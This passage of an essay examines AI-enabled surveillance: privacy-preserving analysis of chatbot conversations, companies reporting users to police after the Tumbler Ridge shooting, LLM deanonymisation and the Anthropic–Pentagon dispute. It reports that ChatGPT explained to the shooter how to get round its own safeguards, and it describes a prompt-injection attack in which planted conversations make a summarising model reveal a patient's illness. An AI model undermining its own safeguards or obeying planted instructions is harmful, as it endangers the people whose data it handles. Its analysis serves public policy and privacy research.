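But DNA screening had an easier political start. Most people never order DNA, the main manufacturers had been screening voluntarily for years, and the customers' chief worry was commercial secrecy, which cryptography protects well. Similarly, European scanning survived partly because companies were already doing it, so governments could present ending it as a loss of protection for children. Apple and the Pentagon, by contrast, were asking people to accept something new. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the design from the effect of these circumstances.

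Compulsory DNA screening would be a better test, because manufacturers and customers who dislike the system could not avoid it. A search of private messages for plots would have almost none of the advantages of DNA screening. It would have to run wherever people talk, its target would be even harder to define than the Pentagon's, and dissidents' messages would be among the first things a corrupt operator would look for.

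## What do AI companies learn from users' conversations, and when do they tell the police?

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their debts and sometimes their wish to hurt someone, so the company running the chatbot might notice a plot that no bank or DNA manufacturer would see. In principle, the company can learn what people in general use the chatbot for without exposing anyone, but to stop a dangerous user, someone has to identify them.

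### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, built a tool called Clio to study general use. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works in six steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and notes features such as the language and what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
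2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes summaries that still contain personal information.
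6. Clio arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to "writing a dark comedy".

Processing users' conversations is very cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so a billion would cost about half a million dollars at the same rate.

Anthropic's researchers tested Clio's accuracy on nearly 20,000 invented conversations in 15 languages, whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 per cent of them under the right topic. On a similar set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84 per cent, perhaps partly because Claude had been reluctant to write realistic examples.

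For the privacy test, a Claude model graded the output from 5,000 real conversations. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. After the first step this fell to about 1.5 per cent, and the grader found none in the group summaries. That is encouraging, but if each group held about 100 conversations, as the paper's cost estimate assumes, there were only about 50 summaries to check. If 5 per cent of all summaries contained identifying information, a sample of 50 would include none of them about one time in 13.

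Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, three research teams each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and saw only summaries and totals. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

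Clio protected privacy much less well in a different test. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on public conversations mixed with invented medical ones. They played an attacker who knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn the illness. The attacker plants conversations that Clio will group with the patient's. The planted conversations contain instructions that make the model reveal the illness in its summary. The attack worked on up to 65 per cent of the patients, and its high-confidence answers were almost always right.

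Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on the real system. The attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations, and his would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Random selection still seems a serious obstacle, because the patient's conversation has to be in the sample too. But a search for plots would cover every conversation, so random selection wouldn't protect it from the attack.

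### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, while those of differential privacy rest on mathematics. Kearns and colleagues used a version that protects only people who are not targets, but the standard version protects everyone. Take two collections of conversations, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them has an extra conversation. For a randomised procedure *M* and any set of possible results *S*, the guarantee takes the same form as theirs:

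Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The number ε limits how much more likely adding or removing one conversation can make any result. If ε is 0, the result can't depend on anyone's data, so it is useless.

A procedure usually meets the limit by adding random numbers. If 150 conversations are about tax and ε is 1, it might report 149 or 151. The change hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether tax is a popular topic, but it hides whether any particular person asked about tax.

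*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of conversations. The system, developed at Google, groups the conversations with a differentially private method, adds random numbers to the group sizes and skips groups that then look too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds random numbers to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. Another model writes the summary from those keywords without seeing any conversation. An attacker who planted conversations could at most influence which keywords the system chose. The privacy guarantee holds however badly the models behave.

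It has a price. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on the same public conversations, and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries:

| ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |

Some of the summaries were also poor. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

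Even the strictest row gives a fairly weak guarantee. Including the amounts for group sizes and for choosing the list of keywords, ε totals 5, so a single conversation could make some result about 150 times more likely. That is an upper limit, and the real leakage is probably much smaller. In one test, a simple attack that tried to tell whether a medical conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. A determined attacker might do better against either. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for somebody who talks to the chatbot every day.

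Google has since applied Urania to people's real requests to Nano Banana, its image generator, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). *SHIP* (2026) compares five such systems that have strict guarantees.

### A method that hides one person also hides one plotter

Differential privacy can't be used to catch a lone plotter, because it limits how much one person's conversation can change the result. Suppose a system with an ε of 1 raised an alarm 99 per cent of the time when one plotter's conversation was in the data, and stayed silent 1 per cent of the time. Without that conversation, it could stay silent at most e times as often, or 2.7 per cent of the time, so it would raise the alarm at least 97 per cent of the time even if there were no plot.

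Clio has a similar limit because it drops small groups. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it therefore switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, so a user who reads it could easily miss this exception.

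In this form Clio has found coordinated groups that nobody knew about. One network of accounts was producing text to manipulate search engines, though no single conversation broke the rules. This is promising for finding plots, but careful plotters would produce far less text than spammers do. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and ran Clio on them. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

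Companies check individual conversations for signs of harm using programs called classifiers. Clio showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs or discussed the fighting strength of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for it to be translated.

The wording of a question can also make innocent users look suspicious. Anthropic warned its outside researchers that if they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however ordinary the conversation. An AI asked what each user was plotting would likewise invent plots, so the question would need to allow the answer "nothing". Even then, plotters are so rare among users that many alarms would be false, and people would have to check them.

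### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its staff review conversations in which users threaten serious harm to others. Automated systems find these conversations, and OpenAI may alert the authorities if the reviewers see an immediate risk, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases*. ChatGPT directs suicidal users to helplines, and OpenAI doesn't report them to the police, in order to protect their privacy, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025).

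OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the reviewers' job is difficult because people talk to ChatGPT about violence when they are frightened by the news, writing fiction or studying history. OpenAI tries to train the model to distinguish these conversations from real threats.

The privacy policies give the companies a lot of discretion. ConductAtlas' *Data Sharing with Law Enforcement and Government Authorities* notes that OpenAI can disclose conversations without a court order if it believes in good faith that this is necessary for safety, among other reasons. Anthropic's policy has a similar clause. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a LessWrong post, lists four grounds for disclosure, which are obeying the law, preventing serious harm, dealing with fraud or other illegal activity, and enforcing Anthropic's terms or protecting its own and others' rights and safety.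 An older version of the policy that ConductAtlas reproduces already mentioned protecting the health and safety of "you or any other person", though the post treats this as a major change. Google's general policy on government requests also lets it volunteer information that it reasonably believes could prevent a death or serious physical injury.

Under policies from 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI normally removed a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. But Anthropic could keep a conversation for up to two years if its systems had flagged it for breaking the company's rules. Google told users of its Gemini chatbot that human reviewers read some conversations, and that it could keep those for up to three years even if the user deleted them.

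### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home and six more people at a school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier.

Some of what happened in between is undisputed. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI said it had identified the suspect's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but its threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it saw no credible or imminent planning. It contacted the RCMP only after the shooting.

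Other details come from anonymous sources. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenes of gun violence, that an automated system flagged them, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Castanet adds that police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. So the police knew about a troubled teenager and OpenAI knew about violent conversations, but nobody connected the two. A call might have led the police to look more closely, or only to another visit, eight months before the attack.

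The word "imminent" was probably the main weakness in OpenAI's threshold. It covers a man who says he is loading a gun but excludes a plot that is still months away, when the police have the best chance of stopping it quietly.

After the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, promising to pass information quickly to Canadian authorities whenever it refers a case of possible violence, direct distressed users to local help and better detect people who repeatedly break its rules. According to Machine Brief's *OpenAI Would Now Alert Police About the Canadian Shooter*, OpenAI said it would report the shooter's account under its new rules. The dispute inside the company continued. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and The Verge that employees had warned about failures to tell the police about violent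 threats.

In September 2026 an American journalist, Mark Follman, published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT explained in them how to get round its own safeguards. If so, part of the failure had nothing to do with the police, because a model that refused consistently would have given her less help even if nobody had reported her.

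Canada's federal government said that Follman's report raised serious questions about OpenAI. British Columbia sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to warn the police. The suit also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is contesting the order. These steps may establish what OpenAI knew, but none of them creates a general duty for AI companies to report threats.

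### Should companies have to report threats?

A company may be the only one that knows about a user's plan, and without a legal duty to act, it decides in private whether to do so. Its staff may disagree, and its managers have a reputation to protect. A law could set the same threshold for every company and let a court examine the decision afterwards. There is a precedent in medicine, where California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

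But a therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer at an AI company may have only a few pages of text from a stranger. If the law punishes companies for missing a threat but not for reporting an innocent person, they will report far too much. German police already find that nearly half the reports they receive from scanning messages for child abuse describe nothing criminal. Mistaken reports about violence can be much more dangerous. According to Storyboard18, critics fear they could bring armed police to innocent people's homes.

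A duty could also silence people who need help. Some people are horrified by violent thoughts they would never act on, and they may tell a chatbot because they are too ashamed to tell anyone else. If they expect it to call the police, they may tell nobody. Nissenbaum made the same argument about patients who fear leaks. OpenAI's separate treatment of suicidal users helps, but some users are a danger to both themselves and others. The Tumbler Ridge shooter also killed herself, and nobody can neatly sort such a person's conversations into those two categories.

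A narrow legal duty to report users to the police would probably do more good than harm. It could apply when a human reviewer finds a credible plan to kill or seriously injure others, even if the attack is months away, and require the company to send only the relevant passages. It would not cover violent fantasies without any sign of planning. The law should also protect reviewers who make an honest mistake, whether they report a user or not, and the police should be able to send a mental health team first. It is unclear whether this duty would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, since OpenAI says it saw no credible planning. A broader rule would have covered it, but also a great many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

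### When the authorities ask first

The authorities can also demand conversations that no reviewer has flagged. Anthropic says it receives government requests for the content of conversations, other account records and emergency disclosure. In its reports on these requests, Anthropic says it challenges requests that are too broad or legally defective. It tells affected users about a request unless it believes the law forbids this, or in extraordinary situations such as an imminent risk of serious harm.

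After *Chatrie*, American police will probably need a warrant to demand the content of users' conversations, which are at least as personal as location records. But a warrant requirement does much less to limit what a company chooses to share, so the company's own threshold for calling the police is an important protection.

People who bring private lawsuits can also obtain users' conversations through the courts. In May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, an obligation that lasted until September. In Canada, OpenAI tried and failed to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The public had a strong interest in seeing those conversations, but a court can order a company to produce any conversation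 it still has, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

### Chatbots whose makers can't read the conversations

A company can't hand over conversations that it never receives or can't read. Someone with a good enough computer can run an open model at home, so that no company receives the conversation. A company can also run the model in secure enclaves and erase each request afterwards. Apple announced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and designed it so that Apple's staff can't see what users send.

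This protects people who want to discuss an illness or criticise a government, but it would also have prevented most of what OpenAI did in June 2025. No reviewer could have read the conversations, and nobody could later have worked out what went wrong. The model could still refuse dangerous requests, and software inside the enclave could end a conversation or block an account, but neither would alert the police. The police would have to rely on worried relatives, purchases of weapons, or the user's own phone, which they can search with a warrant.

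A company could also let a classifier inside the enclave release a conversation when it detects a serious threat. Staff could then read only the flagged conversations, but users would have to trust whoever decides what the classifier flags. Someone planning a murder could avoid the classifier by running an open model at home, which has none unless the user installs one.

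## How does the ability to watch concentrate power?

In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of around 16 million people, and it still couldn't listen to most conversations. A government that wanted to watch everybody had to pay many watchers, any of whom might refuse an order or talk about it later. AI makes surveillance much cheaper and greatly reduces the number of people needed to carry it out.

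### The falling cost of watching

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani (2014) estimated what it cost American police to track a suspect. Following him by car with five officers cost about $275 an hour, while tracking his car with a GPS device for 28 days cost about $0.36 an hour, less than 1/700 as much. The high cost of following people by car had protected the public, because police could afford to follow only those they had good reason to suspect. Bankston and Soltani suggested that judges should be wary of any new method that makes tracking at least ten times cheaper.

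GPS made it cheap to record where people go, which Schneier calls surveillance, and he expects AI to make it cheap to spy on what they say. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, published on Schneier on Security, he imagines asking a machine who has talked about a topic in the past month. The machine could also map an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then finding whom those people instruct. If the recordings already exist, the watcher can ask about a time before anyone was under suspicion.

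Clio processes 100,000 conversations for about $49. Paying someone $50 an hour, roughly what Bankston and Soltani assumed for an officer, to read them at one minute each would cost about $83,000, or 1,700 times as much. A search for plots would probably need a stronger and more expensive model than Clio's, but it would still be cheaper than a human reader.

### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

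People who criticise a government under a made-up name often rely on the effort it would take to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much protection this still gives. In their best result, language models correctly matched 68 per cent of the people they were looking for, and 90 per cent of the matches they proposed were right. The best method without a language model found almost nobody at that level of precision.

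In one test, the researchers removed names and links from accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and had the models match the accounts with LinkedIn profiles. The models found 68 per cent of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55 per cent among 89,000, again at 90 per cent precision. Extending the trend to 100 million accounts gives about 27 per cent, though that is far more accounts than the researchers tested.

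In a separate test, an AI agent searched the web to identify 338 Hacker News users from edited summaries of their posts. It correctly named 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. If it did as well on 10,000 anonymous critics of a government, it would identify about 6,700 of them for at most $40,000. It would also give the police the names of about 740 people who hadn't written the posts.

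The models would probably do worse on people who are trying to stay anonymous. To be able to check the answers, the researchers ran these tests on people who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names and may not have cared much about anonymity. The amount somebody writes also matters. When the researchers split film fans' Reddit posts into two sets, the models linked only 3 per cent of people who had mentioned a single film in both sets, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A careful dissident who writes little may still be fairly hard to find. Lermen and colleagues point out that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also notice. The main change is that a government no longer has to save its investigators for a few important targets.

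### Four ways watching adds to power

*The operator can redefine "dangerous".* Because a language model works from a written description, an operator can switch its target from bombers to strike organisers by rewriting a sentence. Opponents of a government are also much more common than plotters, so a larger share of the flags would be right. If one person in 100 in the imaginary country of 300 million were an active opponent and the error rates stayed the same, that share would rise from about 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. A ruler who wants to frighten people also has little reason to worry about the 9 per cent of flags that are wrong.

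*Knowing people's secrets gives the operator leverage.* A judge who is hiding an affair may rule as the operator tells him to, and the public may never learn why. Vladimiro Montesinos, who in effect ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, bribed judges, politicians and television owners, and secretly filmed many of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) explains that the films helped him hold people to their bargains. They also helped destroy him, because the government collapsed within months of a television channel broadcasting one in 2000. Montesinos had to create much of his compromising material, but an operator who could search everyone's messages would already have plenty.

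*Fewer people can refuse or leak.* In 2025 American immigration officials looked for foreign students and academics who had joined pro-Palestinian protests. Peter Hatch, one of the officials, testified that his office moved analysts from counterterrorism and other work to go through about 5,000 names. They wrote 100 to 200 reports. That September, after hearing from officials who had done the work, a federal judge ruled that the government's effort to deport people for such speech violated the First Amendment. A model could have gone through the names without taking analysts off counterterrorism, and fewer officials would then have been able to testify about the work.

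*The operator can find opponents before they organise.* A protest movement may start with a few dozen people who don't yet know how many others agree with them. If police visit each of them after the first message, there may never be a protest for others to join. According to Barez, Friend and colleagues' *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, the Chinese government's Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang combines camera footage, wifi data and police checkpoint records to flag "risky" people in advance. A country under such a system might look calm, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether its people were content.

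### What a sealed machine would change

The operator could be required to use a model in a secure enclave, with a fixed question, and receive only verdicts. This would help most against blackmail, since an official who never sees a judge's messages can't threaten to publish them. It would also prevent secret changes to the definition of "dangerous" if someone independent had to approve each change.

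A system that protects privacy by removing human readers wouldn't protect a young opposition movement if the approved question covered it, because the police only need its members' names. The system would also make the loss of staff worse. Analysts who read innocent people's files threaten those people's privacy, but they might also tell a journalist that the targets have changed from bombers to trade unionists.

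Privacy protection could also make universal monitoring acceptable to the public, just as few people mind sniffer dogs. If the designers of Total Information Awareness and Apple's photo matching had persuaded people that nobody would see an innocent person's data, both systems might now be running. Stronger privacy protection therefore reduces the harm to each person watched but may greatly increase the number of people watched. Whether that tradeoff is good depends mainly on who can change what the system searches for.

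### The FBI's COINTELPRO

The best-documented American example is COINTELPRO, a group of secret programmes that the FBI ran between 1956 and 1971 to disrupt political organisations. It needed very little technology. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the programmes and reported in 1976.

The FBI first targeted the Communist Party and later the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist groups and the student left. The Church Committee found that headquarters had approved 2,370 actions. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and falsely labelled members as informers. The FBI also investigated the NAACP, a mainstream civil rights organisation, for more than 20 years to find out whether it had communist connections, although a report from the first year had said it tended to avoid communists.

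The committee also found attempts at blackmail. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. King carried on with his work, and journalists generally didn't publish the damaging material about him that the FBI offered them. Presidents also used the FBI for political purposes. Lyndon Johnson asked it to run checks on his critics and on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election.

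Many agents took part in the programme for almost 15 years, but it became public through a burglary rather than a whistleblower. In March 1971, burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and posted the files to newspapers. The FBI's need for staff still helped the burglars, because agents across the country had to get their orders on paper and a small office was easy to rob. If a sealed machine in one data centre did the agents' work, there would be much less to steal.

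### Unrest and facial recognition in China

COINTELPRO shows how officials used their power to watch, but it is hard to tell how much opposition they prevented. *AI-tocracy*, by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023), looks for an effect on opposition in China. It combines records of 9,267 episodes of unrest, taken from news reports, with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

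To test whether facial recognition reduces unrest, the researchers looked at weather that makes people more likely to protest, which officials can't control. Comparing places with and without the technology wouldn't show whether it works, because officials buy it where they expect trouble. In places that had already bought a lot of it, weather that favored protest led to a smaller rise in unrest.

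This suggests that the technology helped officials suppress protest. But those places may also have changed their policing in other ways, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't estimate the effect directly. News reports also miss protests that censors hide. The purchases helped the industry too. Companies that won contracts released about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years, so government spending on repression can also fund the development of better tools for it.

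### Who counts as an extremist?

Democracies also have to decide whom to watch, and several have recently widened their definitions or their methods.

In September 2025, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump told the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate networks behind political violence. Political violence is a legitimate target, but his memorandum, NSPM-7, also lists views that he associates with it, including anti-capitalism and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". An AI model told to look for those views would flag many people who have never considered violence. In December, the attorney general, Pam Bondi, ordered the FBI to compile a list of groups that might be engaged in domestic terrorism.

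In July 2025 the British government banned Palestine Action under terrorism law after its members damaged military aircraft. By the end of the year police had arrested more than 2,000 people, most for holding signs supporting the group. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in February 2026 but left it in force while the government appealed.

In May 2025, Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the country's largest opposition party, the AfD, as a confirmed extremist organisation. That would have made it easier for the agency to use informers and intercept messages, but it suspended the classification within days, when the party challenged it in court. Defenders can point out that Germany's constitution lets the state act against parties that want to abolish democracy, but a government agency was still deciding whether it could spy more freely on the government's main rival.

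In a clearer case of abuse, Hungary's parliament voted in March 2025 to let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride marches. At least 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they wouldn't punish those who took part.

Accusations of abuse come from the right as well as the left. Barez and colleagues list Quiet Skies, which scored American air travellers for risk, among secret systems that legislators learned about only from leaks. In June 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the programme and accused the previous administration of using it against political opponents. She had an obvious interest in making that accusation, but the programme's secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check it.

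None of these governments is known to have had a language model read everybody's messages. The cases show that the list of targets can easily grow and that courts and crowds can sometimes push back. Crowds may find that harder if the police can identify their organisers in advance.

### What American law allows

American agencies can obtain a lot of data about Americans without a warrant, partly because they can buy it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week's location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that this doesn't apply to data that brokers sell to anyone, and no federal statute generally forbids such purchases. The House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to restrict them in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on the bill. *Chatrie* gives opponents of these purchases a better argument, because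 it protects location records that a company holds. But the police in that case had made Google hand over the records, so the ruling didn't settle whether agencies may buy them. In a report released in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that purchased data could help someone commit blackmail.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows agencies to collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target, as long as the targets are abroad. The database also includes messages Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can usually search it for an American's name without a warrant. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI had improperly searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. The FBI tightened its rules, and its reported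 searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024.

In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant to search the Section 702 database for an American's messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years, so the same argument returned in 2026. In a ruling released in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that such a search can itself require a warrant.

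These rules matter more now that a model could combine purchased location data, card payments and intercepted messages into a profile of every American, and much of this might be lawful.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The gap between what is lawful and what is acceptable led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

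In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches. The department said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides might mean different things by "surveillance".

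On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but not for mass domestic surveillance.

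The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official whose four-page memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

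Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. Neither side disputed that Anthropic couldn't access or change a model once the department had deployed it.

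On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

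The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, but the courts also saw the government's motive differently. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy on AI safety for years.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court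 would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Should a company set the limits?

The Pentagon's supporters say that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argued that accountable officials must decide how to fight wars. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. This argument has some force, because a company that can refuse to help a government spy on its citizens could also refuse to help it defend them, and the people who run AI companies might also want too much power.

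Anthropic's supporters reply that a company may decline to sell a service it considers dangerous, and that it knows best where its models fail. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the government shouldn't punish companies for refusing to conduct mass surveillance. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Lin did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

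Voters are also less able to hold a government accountable for secret surveillance than for most policies, because they can't punish what they don't know about. An AI supplier that refuses to do the work can make the issue public. Its refusal can also partly replace the refusals that might once have come from officials, since its AI would do work that otherwise needed thousands of analysts.

But it is a weak substitute. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Anthropic's limit also existed only in its contract. The company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

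It would be better for Congress to decide which searches of Americans' data are lawful, and for suppliers to remain free to refuse work openly. The government can choose another product if a supplier publishes its restrictions, but a hidden restriction would come close to a secret loyalty. Until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision about what is lawful to the officials who want to do the searching.

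### A detector that protects tyrants

Even an honestly run system that found only genuine plots to seize power could help tyrants stay in power, because some of those plots are against them. On 25 April 1974, a group of mostly junior officers overthrew the dictatorship that had ruled Portugal for more than 40 years, and the country held free elections a year later. The officers had planned in secret and broken the law, so a good detector would have exposed them to the secret police.

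Researchers disagree about how often coups lead to democracy. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2014) found that competitive elections followed most successful coups after 1991. *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (Derpanopoulos and colleagues, 2016) found that coups against dictators more often led to another dictatorship than to democracy. But even if most coups do harm, the possibility of one restrains a dictator, because he has to keep his officers reasonably content. A system that detected every plot would remove that restraint.

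A defender of the detector could propose that it look only for unconstitutional seizures of power. This is a strong reply in a working democracy, where people can vote out a bad government and so lose little if they can't overthrow it by force. It would also cover coups by a sitting leader. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law after planning it with a small circle of associates, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. A detector might have given some warning, but only if someone other than Yoon's officials had been running it.

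The reply is much weaker once a tyrant has taken power, because he can rewrite the constitution. In July 2025 El Salvador's legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controls, approved unlimited presidential re-election in a single day. A detector of unconstitutional plots would have had nothing to report. If such a president later became a tyrant, the same detector would classify his rule as lawful and any attempt to remove him by force as a plot.

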